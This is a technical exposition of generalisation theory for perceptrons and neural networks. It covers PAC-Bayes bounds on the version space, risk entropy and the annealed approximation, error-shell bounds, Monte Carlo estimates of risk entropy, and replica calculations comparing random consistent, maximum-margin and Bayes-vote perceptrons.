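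For loads below 2, a simpler argument shows that a large perceptron can fit the training data even when its arrow is at right angles to the teacher's. If the inputs are Gaussian, the part of each input along the teacher's arrow is independent of the part at right angles to it. The label depends only on the first part and such a student uses only the second, so for this student the labels are no different from coin tosses. The student still has p − 1 free weights, and, as Abbara and colleagues recall, a large perceptron can fit coin-toss labels as long as there are fewer than two examples per weight.

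Up to a load of 2, then, the version space of a large perceptron almost certainly contains an arrow at right angles to the teacher's. This student fits every training example and has a risk of 1/2. It classifies the examples with a little room to spare, so tilting its arrow slightly further from the teacher's gives a student that still fits the data but does worse than guessing. A guarantee that covers every consistent perceptron is therefore useless at these loads. Yet a random consistent perceptron errs on only about a quarter of new examples when the load reaches 2, because such bad students take up a negligible part of the version space.

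### A guarantee from the size of the version space

The average-case results so far assume a teacher drawn from the reference measure or a particular source of inputs, but PAC-Bayes bounds assume neither. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability.) In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) proved guarantees that use a prior but hold for any source of independent examples, whether or not the prior is accurate. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes the earlier result as a bound for a hypothesis drawn at random from a set U, using the prior restricted to U and rescaled. If U is the version space, the learner that draws this hypothesis is the Gibbs learner.

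When the training error is zero, the bound has a short proof. A hypothesis with risk r < 1 gets a score of (1 − r)⁻ᵐ if it fits all m training examples and zero otherwise. It fits them all with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, so its expected score is 1. The average score over the reference measure therefore has an expected value of at most 1. Scores are never negative, so by Markov's inequality this average is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. When this holds, the average score within the version space is at most 1/(Vδ), where V is the measure of the version space, because all hypotheses outside it score zero.

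The score rises ever more steeply with the risk, so the score that corresponds to the average risk is no higher than the average score. Solving for the average risk gives

average risk in the version space ≤ 1 − (Vδ)^(1/m) ≤ ln(1/(Vδ))/m.

This is the union bound with 1/V in place of |F|. For V = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.053. In the example with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, V = 0.1 means that 100 of them fit the training data. The bound for one of these chosen at random is about half of the 0.099 that holds for all 100.

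The published bounds also cover distributions over hypotheses that make training errors, and they are weaker in this special case. McAllester proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over hypotheses satisfies

average risk ≤ average training error + √[(D + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2)/(2m − 1)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, that is, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. For the Gibbs learner, the training error is zero and D is ln(1/V), because Q is simply 1/V times the prior inside the version space. The same values of V, m and δ now give 0.245. Most of the loss comes from the square root, which is appropriate for hypotheses with a substantial training error but wasteful for those with none.

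The following year, Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, halved the logarithmic dependence on the sample size in a version of the theorem without this defect. For zero training error it becomes

average risk ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/V) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m),

or 0.080 in the example. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, obtains the same figure for a single random draw instead of the average, with the probability δ now covering bad luck in the draw as well as in the data. This matters in practice because a learner that draws once has to use the hypothesis it gets.

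For a finite set of hypotheses, the distribution that minimises the bound in McAllester's theorem is a Gibbs distribution at a positive temperature. Accepting a few training errors can therefore lower the bound if doing so lets the distribution cover a larger volume of hypotheses.

### Why the average can be safe when some members are not

A large version space guarantees a low average risk, but individual members can still have a high risk. A hypothesis with a risk above 0.1 that fits all 100 examples has a score of more than 37,000. Since the average score in the example is at most 200, such hypotheses make up no more than about 0.5% of the version space. Those with a risk of 1/2 or more make up less than one part in 10²⁷. The bound can't exclude them, because the perceptron's version space contains them at loads below 2.

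The total score is at most 1/δ, so the argument also works for any smaller region of the version space, with the region's own measure in place of V. If a learner always draws from a region with a measure of one millionth, the bound on its expected risk rises from 0.053 to 0.168. For one of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the measure is 0.001 and the bound is 0.099, the same as the union bound. In a continuum, a single hypothesis usually has measure zero, so the argument gives no guarantee. An algorithm that systematically favours a small part of the version space may still do well, but we can't show that with this argument. Maurer similarly notes that his own theorem doesn't explain how a deterministic algorithm such as simple gradient descent finds hypotheses that generalise.

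The bound holds for any teacher because V is measured after the data have arrived. If the reference measure gives little weight to hypotheses that resemble the teacher, V will be tiny and the bound weak. The extreme case is labels chosen by coin tosses. Each hypothesis fits m of them with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the average value of V is also 2⁻ᵐ. Substituting this into 1 − (Vδ)^(1/m) gives slightly more than 1/2, which is consistent with the error rate of 1/2 that every hypothesis has on coin tosses.

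On real data the required measure can be very small. Maurer considers MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which a learner can reach an error of about 0.01 after 10,000 training examples. For his bound to account for this, the hypotheses with a training error below about 0.001 need a total measure of only about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. He finds this reassuring because the bound doesn't require good hypotheses to be common. But such a measure is too small to estimate by drawing hypotheses from the reference measure and counting how many fit, so in practice the bound is easier to use for explaining good generalisation than for predicting it.

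## How many hypotheses have each risk, and how many survive training

A second way to find the expected risk works even when the version space is too small to measure directly. The first step is to find what share of all hypotheses has each risk, which doesn't depend on the training data. The second is to find what fraction of the hypotheses at each risk fit the training data.

### Many bad hypotheses, few good ones

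Suppose one hypothesis in a million is good, with a risk of 0.1, and the rest are bad, with a risk of 0.5. A hypothesis picked at random before training is almost certainly bad. But each training example eliminates, on average, half of the remaining bad hypotheses and a tenth of the good ones, so the ratio of good to bad grows by a factor of about 1.8 per example. After 20 examples, good hypotheses make up about 11% of the survivors, and after 30 they make up 98%. The expected risk of a random survivor falls from 0.45 after 20 examples to 0.11 after 30.

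Real problems have a whole range of risks. Let ρ(r) be the distribution of risks under the reference measure, so that ρ(r)dr is the share of hypotheses with a risk between r and r + dr. Let the training ratio p(r|D) be the fraction of the hypotheses with risk r that fit the training set D. (This p is unrelated to the number of weights.) The product ρ(r)p(r|D) is then the share of hypotheses that have risk r and also survive, and the Gibbs risk is

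∫ r ρ(r) p(r|D) dr / ∫ ρ(r) p(r|D) dr.

The denominator is the measure of the version space. Any constant factor in ρ cancels, so we only need to know how common each risk is relative to the others.

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) concluded in *Exhaustive Learning* that learning curves depend only on the distribution of "generalization abilities" over the networks, which is fixed before learning starts. This is true if we replace the training ratio with its average over training sets, which for every problem is the survival probability (1 − r)ᵐ from the union bound. The actual ratio also depends on whether hypotheses of equal risk err on the same inputs, which can't be determined from ρ.

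### The balance point

ρ typically rises steeply with r and the training ratio falls steeply, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The risk entropy is s(r) = ln ρ(r), and μ(r) is the average of ln p(r|D) over training sets. For a typical training set, the share of hypotheses that have risk r and survive is roughly exp(s(r) + μ(r)).

In a large system both terms are large, with s growing in proportion to the number of weights and μ in proportion to the number of examples. Small differences in the exponent then become enormous differences in number, and nearly all the survivors have a risk close to the value where the exponent is greatest. There the two slopes cancel:

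s′(r) + μ′(r) = 0.

Hypotheses with risk below the balance point are too few to matter, and too few of those above it survive training. Belcher and colleagues add that ln p(r|D) varies between training sets by order √m, which is small compared with μ, so the balance point is nearly the same for all typical training sets.

Experiments with simpler models support the picture of a narrow peak. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen and Klusowski (2020) computed the full distribution of test errors among linear and random-feature classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, using both real and synthetic data. The errors tended to cluster around a small typical value, far below the error of the worst classifier that fit the same data.

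### The annealed approximation

The hard part is μ, since the average of a logarithm is difficult to compute. The annealed approximation replaces it with the logarithm of the average, which we already know:

μ(r) ≈ ln (1 − r)ᵐ = m ln(1 − r).

Its slope is −m/(1 − r), so the balance condition becomes s′(r) = m/(1 − r), and the risk entropy alone determines the answer.

For the perceptron with a teacher and spherically symmetric inputs, ρ follows from geometry. The weight vectors at an angle θ from the teacher's form a sphere of radius sin θ with p − 2 dimensions. On an ordinary globe, where p = 3, this is a circle of latitude, and its length is proportional to sin θ. In general the size is proportional to sin^(p−2) θ. Since the risk is θ/π,

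ρ(r) ∝ sin^(p−2)(πr), and s(r) = (p − 2) ln sin(πr) + constant.

With 100 weights, the density of perceptrons at a risk of 0.1 is about 10⁻⁵⁰ of the density at 0.5. Almost every random perceptron therefore does about as well as guessing. For a risk of 0.1 to be more common than 0.5 after training, the training data must reduce the density at 0.5 by about 10⁵⁰ times as much as the density at 0.1.

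The slope of s is (p − 2)π cot(πr). For large p, dividing the balance condition by p gives

π(1 − r) cot(πr) = α,

where α is the load. The left-hand side falls steadily from infinity at r = 0 to zero at r = 1/2, so there is exactly one solution for each load and the risk declines without jumps. It is 0.35 at a load of 1, 0.27 at 2 and 0.089 at 10. When r is small, π cot(πr) is close to 1/r, the condition reduces to (1 − r)/r = α, and the risk is 1/(1 + α), or about 1/α at large load.

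The approximation has the right form but does not reproduce the constant of 0.62 given earlier. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, it gives a risk of 0.0099 instead of 0.0062.

### Why the approximation is usually pessimistic

The arrows on a page are perceptrons with two weights. An arrow's risk is proportional to its angle from the true arrow, and all angles are equally common, so ρ(r) = 1 for every risk between 0 and 1. Two weights are too few for a sharp peak, but we can do the integrals directly. Replacing the training ratio with (1 − r)ᵐ gives an expected risk of 1/(m + 2), while the exact value from the first section is 2/(3(m + 1)). The two agree when m = 1, but as m grows the annealed value approaches 1.5 times the exact one. Since we did the integrals exactly, this error comes entirely from replacing the training ratio.

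Replacing the training ratio by its average in both integrals is equivalent to averaging the Gibbs risk over training sets, with each set weighted by V, the measure of its version space. This gives more weight to training sets that leave a large version space, which are usually uninformative and have a high Gibbs risk. A single example always leaves half of the arrows, so every one-example training set has the same weight and the annealed figure is exact.

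The bias gets worse in large systems, where the average training ratio can be far above any value one is likely to see. Suppose each example leaves either 90% or 50% of a group of hypotheses, with equal probability. The average fraction left after 100 examples is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But a typical sequence contains about 50 of each kind and leaves 0.9⁵⁰ × 0.5⁵⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, about 70 times less. Rare sequences in which unusually many examples leave 90% pull the average up. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) explain this effect for the volume of the version space in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*. A product of many random contributions tends towards a log-normal distribution, whose mean differs from its most probable value. The logarithm of the product is a sum, so its average does describe the typical case.

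The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so μ(r) is at most m ln(1 − r). The balance point depends on slopes, so the annealed risk is too high only if the gap between the two also grows with r. In a realisable problem the gap grows at least initially, because it is zero at r = 0, where hypotheses survive every training set. When the gap grows, typical training sets eliminate more high-risk hypotheses than the approximation predicts, and the true balance point lies at a lower risk.

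Belcher and colleagues put a figure on the gap. They write the training ratio as a product of survival factors, one for each example, and treat the factors as independent because the examples are. By the central limit theorem, ln p(r|D) is then approximately normal, with some variance σ²(r), and the mean of a log-normal variable gives

μ(r) = m ln(1 − r) − σ²(r)/2.

This is a heuristic, because each factor is the fraction of the *remaining* hypotheses that survive, and which ones remain depends on the earlier examples. On the page, only two arrows have a given risk below 1/2, one on each side of the true arrow, and no single example can eliminate both. Once one of them is gone, the survival factor for the next example can be 0 or 1 but not 1/2. The dependence is less extreme in high dimensions, but in Belcher and colleagues' own calculation for the perceptron, μ still depends on how similar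 the surviving weight vectors have become, which changes during training. Even if the factors were independent, the central limit theorem would describe typical fluctuations, while the mean of the ratio comes mostly from rare, large ones. The formula is best read as explaining the direction of the error.

In their 1992 paper, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby compared the annealed theory with the exact replica theory of the perceptron. They found that the annealed theory was a very good approximation for realisable rules but generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve when the rule was unrealisable.

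### How the last errors disappear

Late in training, only the lowest risks matter. Let R_min be the lowest risk that any hypothesis has, and suppose that just above it ρ(r) grows as (r − R_min)ᵃ. Belcher and colleagues call a the growth exponent. Then s′(r) = a/(r − R_min), and the annealed balance condition is

a/(r − R_min) = m/(1 − r).

Cross-multiplying gives a(1 − r) = m(r − R_min). Since 1 − r equals (1 − R_min) − (r − R_min), we can collect the terms in r − R_min and obtain

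r − R_min = a(1 − R_min)/(a + m).

With R_min = 0 and a = 100, the risk is 0.1 after 900 examples and 0.05 after 1,900. (The formula printed in the paper appears to be upside down. It tends to 1/(1 − R_min) as m grows, when it should tend to zero. The approximation a/m that the paper gives for large m and small R_min is correct.)

The exponent depends on how the risk rises as the weights move away from the best setting. In a direction where it rises linearly, a hypothesis can move a distance proportional to x before the excess risk reaches x. Where it rises quadratically, the distance is proportional to √x. With d₁ directions of the first kind and d₂ of the second, the volume of weights with an excess risk below x grows as x to the power d₁ + d₂/2. The density ρ is the derivative of this volume, so

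a = d₁ + d₂/2 − 1.

For the perceptron with a teacher, the risk is proportional to the angle and the weight vector can turn in p − 1 directions, so a = p − 2, which agrees with the sine formula. Directions that leave the risk unchanged do not count towards the exponent. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The exponent can therefore be well below the number of weights.

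Belcher and colleagues think that *a* depends mainly on the architecture and plays a role like that of the VC dimension, but is of little use for predicting performance in practice, because most of the learning often happens before the law applies. For a perceptron separating two overlapping clusters of inputs, they find that the law applies only once the excess risk is far below R_min.

The law has a further problem when R_min is above zero. Its derivation uses the probability (1 − r)ᵐ of fitting every example. But if even the best hypothesis errs on new data, a learner of limited capacity will eventually be unable to fit its training set as m grows, and m is large in the late stage. The law is much better justified for realisable problems.

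### Error shells and sudden drops

Haussler and colleagues also weighed the number of hypotheses at each risk against their chance of surviving training, and proved bounds for finite sets of hypotheses without any annealed approximation. They sort the hypotheses into error shells, one for each value of the risk. A shell of Q hypotheses with risk ε has on average Q(1 − ε)ᵐ survivors after m training examples, and the probability that any survive is at most this number. Adding these averages over all shells at or above a given risk bounds the probability that any hypothesis with at least that risk fits the training data. This sum is a union bound that uses each hypothesis's actual risk.

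Counting the hypotheses at each risk can give a much tighter bound than using only their total number. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 random binary digits, and each hypothesis gives the label +1 when every digit in some chosen subset is 1. If the teacher's subset is empty, every label is +1, and a hypothesis that requires i digits to be 1 survives each example with probability 2⁻ⁱ. After m examples, the expected number of wrong survivors, summed over all i from 1 to 1,000, is (1 + 2⁻ᵐ)¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1. This is about 0.03 for 15 examples, so with 95% confidence 15 examples eliminate every hypothesis except the teacher. The union bound over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses requires almost 1,400 examples to guarantee the same result, because it must bring the risk below 1/2, the smallest non-zero risk here.

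The result depends on the teacher. If the teacher labels every input −1 instead, hypotheses that require many digits are almost always right, so training removes them very slowly. Haussler and colleagues' bound then falls gradually, roughly as the inverse of the number of examples, with a logarithmic correction.

To see the shape of a whole learning curve, they let the number of weights p and the number of examples grow together at a fixed load α. If a shell at risk ε contains about exp(p s(ε)) hypotheses, where s now stands for the logarithm of their number per weight, the expected number of survivors is

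exp(p[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

Haussler and colleagues call s(ε) the entropy and −α ln(1 − ε) the energy. Where the energy is larger than the entropy, the expected number of survivors tends to zero as p grows. Let ε* be the highest risk at which the two curves cross. They proved, under mild conditions, that the probability that some consistent hypothesis has a risk noticeably above ε* tends to zero.

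In the annealed approximation, the Gibbs learner's risk is at the balance point, where the bracket is greatest, because most survivors have about that risk. The bound is at the crossing, where the bracket reaches zero. At higher risks, the expected number of survivors is less than one.

Their main example is a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with a teacher of the same kind. The number of hypotheses that differ from the teacher in j weights is the binomial coefficient "p choose j", and their overlap with the teacher is 1 − 2j/p. From these one obtains

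s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2)),

where H is the binary entropy, now in natural logarithms. The curve is a single hump with its top at a risk of 1/2. At a load of 1, the energy crosses it exactly at the top, so the bound is no better than guessing. As the load rises, the crossing moves down the left side of the hump until, at a risk of about 0.25, the two curves only just touch. This happens at a load of 1.448. Above that load the energy exceeds the entropy at every risk greater than zero, and the bound drops from 0.25 to 0 in one step.

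The jump occurs because the teacher has few close neighbours. Only p hypotheses differ from it in a single weight, and each has a risk of about 0.64/√p. At 10,000 weights and a load of 1.5, each has a probability of about e⁻⁹⁵ of surviving training, so almost certainly none of the 10,000 does. The consistent hypotheses are therefore the teacher and others much further away, and once training eliminates those, only the teacher is left. A perceptron with continuous weights has hypotheses at every distance from the teacher, so its risk can shrink gradually.

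The sudden drop in the upper bound proves that any consistent learner reaches zero risk by a load of 1.448, with a probability that tends to one as p grows, but not that the risk itself drops suddenly. According to replica calculations, the Gibbs learner's risk jumps to zero earlier, at a load of 1.245, and computer enumerations of all hypotheses for up to 32 weights are consistent with this. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, had already found such a jump in the annealed approximation, with simulations that agreed qualitatively at low temperature. The union bound and VC theory do not show the jump. For 10,000 weights, the union bound gives zero risk only after about a million examples, while the shell bound gives it after about 14,500.

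An entropy curve with two humps can produce two drops in the learning curve with a plateau between them. A small hump to the left of a much larger one may have no visible effect, because the examples needed to eliminate the hypotheses in the large hump have already eliminated those in the small one. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. They also constructed, for almost any entropy curve, a learning problem in which the worst consistent hypothesis does nearly as badly as their bound allows, so these shapes are not just artefacts of the method.

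However, drawing the entropy curve requires knowing the source of the inputs, and often the teacher. Haussler and colleagues therefore call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They had no definitive extension to infinite sets of hypotheses.

### Measuring the risk entropy of neural networks

Nobody can calculate ρ(r) for a deep network from first principles, but a computer can estimate the slope of its logarithm, s(r). Belcher and colleagues did this in 2022 with Markov chain Monte Carlo. They ran a random walk that visits each setting w of the weights with frequency proportional to exp(−βR(w)), where R(w) is the risk, estimated on held-out data, and β sets how strongly the walk favours low risk. At each step the computer proposes a change to the weights. It accepts the change if the risk falls, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the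 increase in risk. Once the walk settles, its average risk r is close to the point where s′(r) = β. Repeating this for many values of β gives the slope of s at many risks, and integrating these slopes gives s up to an additive constant.

Belcher and colleagues first measured a convolutional network with about 1.1 million weights on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where random weights have a risk of 0.9. They obtained the annealed risk directly by sampling weights with probability proportional to (1 − r)ᵐ. It fell very quickly over the first few examples, but the same network trained in the usual way on m examples had a lower risk. They attribute much of the difference to fluctuations that the annealed approximation ignores. They concede that the walk may not have settled at large β, which would make the annealed risk look too high. Ordinary training may also favour better hypotheses than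 a random draw would, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

The second set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As the risk decreased, the entropy fell more slowly for a convolutional network than for a network made of only its final, fully connected layers, so low-risk weights were relatively more common in the convolutional network. The researchers then replaced the photographs' labels with the outputs of a copy of the convolutional network that they had trained on other, randomly labelled photographs. Some setting of the weights reproduces these labels perfectly, so the problem is realisable. Yet even at β = 1,000 the average risk was barely below 0.9. Belcher and colleagues conclude that the match between architecture and data matters far more than capacity, which was the same for both sets of labels.

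The conclusion is plausible, but the measurement covers only the very beginning of learning. In the annealed approximation, equating the conditions s′(r) = β and s′(r) = m/(1 − r) gives m = β(1 − r), so at a risk of 0.9, β = 1,000 corresponds to just 100 examples. For the relabelled photographs, the curve at lower risks is extrapolated from a few barely significant points, and the researchers say to treat this extrapolation with caution. They also warn that the time the walk needs to settle often grows exponentially with β. If the walk hasn't yet found the low-risk weights, the result is the same as if the network had hardly any.

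Later work uses the Wang–Landau algorithm, which is better suited to rare hypotheses. It keeps a running estimate of how many hypotheses have each level of error and steers the walk away from levels with high estimates, until it visits all levels about equally often. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, applied it to networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. They counted hypotheses by training error only, so their counts don't show how many hypotheses have each risk.

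Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, counted networks by training and test accuracy together. Among networks that fit all the training examples, the count at each test accuracy estimates ρ(r)p(r|D), the product in the formula for the Gibbs risk, without the annealed approximation. For a convolutional network with 75,958 binary weights on MNIST, this count peaked at a risk of 0.72 with 30 training examples, 0.33 with 300 and 0.25 with 600. The peaks also narrowed as the training set grew, in all three architectures they tried and on both MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images.

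Putting the last of these figures into the annealed balance condition gives the risk entropy a slope of 600/0.75, or 800, at a risk of 0.25. Lowering the risk there by one percentage point would reduce the share of hypotheses by a factor of about e⁸, or 3,000. The true factor is probably larger, because the annealed approximation tends to understate how quickly survival falls with risk. Such measurements still take a lot of computing. Pakman and colleagues needed about 300 hours for this network with 600 examples, even though they searched only a ten-point range of test accuracy around a peak they had found by trial and error.

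## The learning curve of a random consistent perceptron

Consider again the teacher–student setting, with spherically symmetric inputs and m = αp training examples. For perceptrons with real weights, calculating the fluctuations that the annealed approximation leaves out gives the exact learning curve in the limit of many weights. At large α the risk is 0.625/α, compared with 1/α in the annealed approximation.

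### Averaging a logarithm by way of powers

Let V be the measure of the version space. As with the training ratio, rare training sets dominate the average of V, while the average of ln V describes the typical case. When p is large, V is roughly e^(ps) for almost every training set, where s is the average of ln V divided by p and depends only on the load.

Averaging ln V directly is hard. Averaging V, V² or V³ is much easier, because Vⁿ is the probability that n students, drawn independently from the reference measure, all fit the training set. The replica method takes its name from these n copies of the student. One calculates the average of Vⁿ for whole numbers n, assumes that the formula also holds for fractions, and lets n shrink to zero. For small n, Vⁿ = e^(n ln V) ≈ 1 + n ln V, so

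average of ln V = limit of (average of Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

Physicists first used the method for disordered magnets, and Elizabeth Gardner then applied it to perceptrons, as Lucibello and Malatesta recount.

### Two overlaps that turn out to be one

Two numbers describe the result. The first, q, is the overlap of two students drawn at random from the same version space, and the second, R, is the overlap of such a student with the teacher. Physicists call them order parameters because each summarises the state of a system with many components, as magnetisation does for a magnet. Before training, q is close to 0 because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and it approaches 1 as the version space shrinks. R determines the risk, ε = arccos(R)/π.

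If the teacher is drawn from the reference measure, q and R are equal. If we sort the perceptrons into cells by their labels for the m inputs, as in the bound on total mistakes, V takes the value μ(c) with probability μ(c). The average of Vⁿ is therefore the sum of μ(c)ⁿ⁺¹ over all cells, which is the probability that n + 1 independently drawn perceptrons give identical labels to all m inputs. The teacher is one of these n + 1 perceptrons and is interchangeable with the others. Lucibello and Malatesta keep q and R separate in their calculation for weights of +1 or −1, and remark that the two are always equal in the solution. On the sphere, the result also holds for any fixed teacher, because all directions are equivalent.

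### The calculation

Suppose that every pair among the n + 1 perceptrons has the same overlap q. We still need to find how common such sets of perceptrons are and how likely the perceptrons in a set are to agree on all the inputs.

For two perceptrons at an angle θ, with overlap q = cos θ, the sine formula for the density of risks gives sin^(p−2) θ as the answer to the first question. This is about (1 − q²)^(p/2) when p is large. For n + 1 perceptrons, the determinant of their overlap matrix replaces 1 − q². The matrix has 1 on the diagonal and q everywhere else, so its determinant is (1 − q)ⁿ(1 + nq).

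As for agreement, each perceptron's weighted sum on a random input, scaled to variance one, has the form √q t + √(1 − q) z. Here t is common to all the perceptrons, each has its own z, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. Let H(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and let γ = √(q/(1 − q)). For a given t, each sum is positive with probability H(−γt). All n + 1 perceptrons therefore agree on the input with probability

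2 ∫ Dt H(−γt)ⁿ⁺¹,

where Dt = exp(−t²/2) dt/√(2π), the integral runs over all real t, and the factor 2 covers the case where all the sums are negative. The inputs are independent, so the probability of agreement on all of them is the m-th power of this. Together,

average of Vⁿ ≈ exp( p { ½ ln[(1 − q)ⁿ(1 + nq)] + α ln[2 ∫ Dt H(−γt)ⁿ⁺¹] } ).

When p is large, the value of q that makes the exponent greatest outweighs all others. With n = 1 the integral term is 1 − arccos(q)/π, the probability that two perceptrons agree, and the formula reproduces the annealed approximation. As n goes to zero, both terms in the exponent become proportional to n, which leaves

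s = ½[ln(1 − q) + q] + 2α ∫ Dt H(−γt) ln H(−γt).

The first term falls as q rises, because few perceptrons lie so close together. The second rises, because perceptrons that resemble the teacher survive more examples. To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero, integrate by parts once and rescale t by √(1 − q). With R written for q, this gives

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) ∫ Dt exp(−Rt²/2) / H(−√R t).

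Belcher and colleagues derive an equivalent equation by a different method. They apply the replica method to the training ratio at each risk, add the risk entropy and look for the balance point. The condition q = R then follows from the maximisation.

### Few examples and many

The equation is easiest to use by choosing R, evaluating the integral and solving for the load α. The integral rises only from 2 at R = 0 to 2.264 at R = 1, so the load increases steadily with R. Each load therefore has exactly one solution, and the risk falls without jumps as the load grows. The risk is 0.338 at a load of 1, 0.240 at 2, 0.118 at 5 and 0.0615 at 10. The annealed values for the same loads are 0.354, 0.271, 0.155 and 0.089.

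For few examples, R is small and H is close to 1/2 wherever the integrand matters. The integral is then 2 and the equation reduces to R ≈ 2α/π. Since arccos(R) ≈ π/2 − R,

ε ≈ 1/2 − 2α/π².

The annealed balance condition gives the same initial drop in generalisation error below chance level. Fluctuations between training sets matter only once the students have begun to resemble one another.

For many examples, R approaches 1 and the integral approaches 2.264. The left-hand side becomes 1/√(1 − R), so

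1 − R ≈ (π/2.264)²/α² ≈ 1.926/α².

Near R = 1 the angle between student and teacher is √(2(1 − R)), which is 1.963/α here. Dividing by π gives

ε ≈ 0.625/α.

At a load of 10 this estimate is already within 2% of the exact value.

In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, Rosenow and Kühn (2024) ask students to derive these large-load results and one for the volume, s ≈ −ln α, up to an additive constant. Doubling the training set thus divides V by 2ᴺ for a perceptron with N weights. With 100 weights and a load of 10, s is about −2.48, so the version space typically fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ of the sphere.

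The same result gives the information in each label. Since s falls by 1/α per unit of load, the next label carries about 1/α nats, or 1.44/α bits. The general bound of half a mistake per bit then limits the Gibbs learner's risk to 0.72/α. The true risk is 13% lower, so the bound is nearly tight for perceptrons.

### Why the centre of the version space does better

Let c be the average of all the weight vectors in the version space. Given the training set, teacher and student are independent draws from that space. In high dimensions, their deviations from c are nearly orthogonal and have nearly the same length, δ. The squared distance from student to teacher is therefore 2δ², by Pythagoras' theorem, while the squared distance from c to the teacher is δ². When the version space is small, risk is proportional to distance, so a random student has √2 times the risk of c.

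The argument also gives the centre's risk at any load. The squared length of c is R, the average overlap of two students. Before c is rescaled, its overlap with the teacher is also R. The cosine of the angle between c and the teacher is therefore R/√R = √R, so the centre's risk is arccos(√R)/π.

The Bayes vote has this risk too. On a new input, the students' weighted sums scatter symmetrically around the sum that c produces, so the majority takes the sign of that sum. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* calls c the central-point perceptron and cites proofs that it matches the vote when inputs and teacher have no special structure. Large perceptrons therefore avoid the vote's usual drawback, that its rule may not be one of the hypotheses. The centre also fits all the training examples, because if two weight vectors classify an example correctly,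 so does their sum.

Early in training, the vote's advantage is clearest in how far each risk has fallen below 1/2. When R is small, the Gibbs learner's risk is about 1/2 − R/π and the centre's is about 1/2 − √R/π, and √R is much larger than R. With one example for every ten weights, the Gibbs learner errs on 48% of new inputs and the vote on 42%, so the vote's risk has fallen about four times as far. The ratio of the Gibbs learner's risk to the vote's is still close to 1 at that point, and rises to 1.33 at a load of 1 and 1.41 at a load of 10.

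### The maximum-margin perceptron

Another way to pick a central point is to choose the maximum-margin perceptron, the consistent perceptron whose dividing surface is as far as possible from the nearest training example. It is the basis of the support vector machine. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon list its large-load constant with those of the Gibbs learner and the Bayes vote in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*. The last column of the table divides each constant by 0.01.

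| Choice of perceptron | Risk at large load | Examples per weight for a risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random consistent, annealed approximation | 1/α | 100 |
| Random consistent, exact | 0.625/α | 62 |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005/α | 50 |
| Bayes vote, or centre of the version space | 0.442/α | 44 |

Pythagoras' theorem also explains the third row. A perceptron computed from the training data contains no information about where the teacher lies relative to c beyond what c already contains. Its deviation from c is therefore on average at right angles to the teacher's, so their squared distances from c add up to the squared distance between them. Since (0.5005/0.442)² is about 1.28, the maximum-margin perceptron's squared distance from c is about 0.28δ², which puts it roughly half as far from c as a random student.

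The average of k random students has squared distance δ²/k from c, which gives a constant of 0.442√(1 + 1/k). With four students the constant is 0.494, slightly better than maximum margin. A learner that can draw several consistent perceptrons therefore does much better by averaging their weights than by keeping just one.

Buhot and colleagues found that the maximum-margin perceptron and c do not coincide, although both are central in some sense. In units where a typical example lies at a distance of about 1 from the dividing surface, the maximum margin is 1.004/α at large loads. Most training examples lie farther than this from the surface of the Bayes-optimal perceptron, but a few lie much closer. The centre of gravity is therefore near the boundary of the version space, and Buhot and colleagues suggest that the space may be far from spherical. This also helps explain why, as they mention,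 some training methods reach a lower risk than maximum margin even though they misclassify a few training examples.

Standard methods can get very close to the optimum. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proved a formula for the risk of classifiers that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights, when the teacher's weights are normally distributed. Logistic regression with the best penalty came extremely close to the Bayes-optimal risk at every load they examined. Maximum margin was somewhat further away, and ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares, never came close.

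These constants apply to unstructured inputs. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) derives exact limits for the maximum-margin classifier, including for correlated inputs, and shows that the shape of the error curve depends on the correlations and on the teacher's orientation relative to them.

### Assumptions and finite sizes

The replica derivation takes p to infinity at a fixed load. This justifies treating the weighted sums as normally distributed and ignoring every q except the best. The derivation takes this limit before letting n go to zero, which is the step mathematicians objected to.

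The other assumption is replica symmetry, which means that all pairs of students have the same overlap. It would fail if the version space consisted of separate clumps, since two students from one clump would be more alike than two from different clumps. This can't happen with real weights, because each example leaves half of the sphere and the intersection of such halves is a single convex region. Belcher and colleagues add that Gardner checked the stability of the symmetric solution. The convexity argument no longer applies when no perceptron fits all the examples, or when weights can only be +1 or −1.

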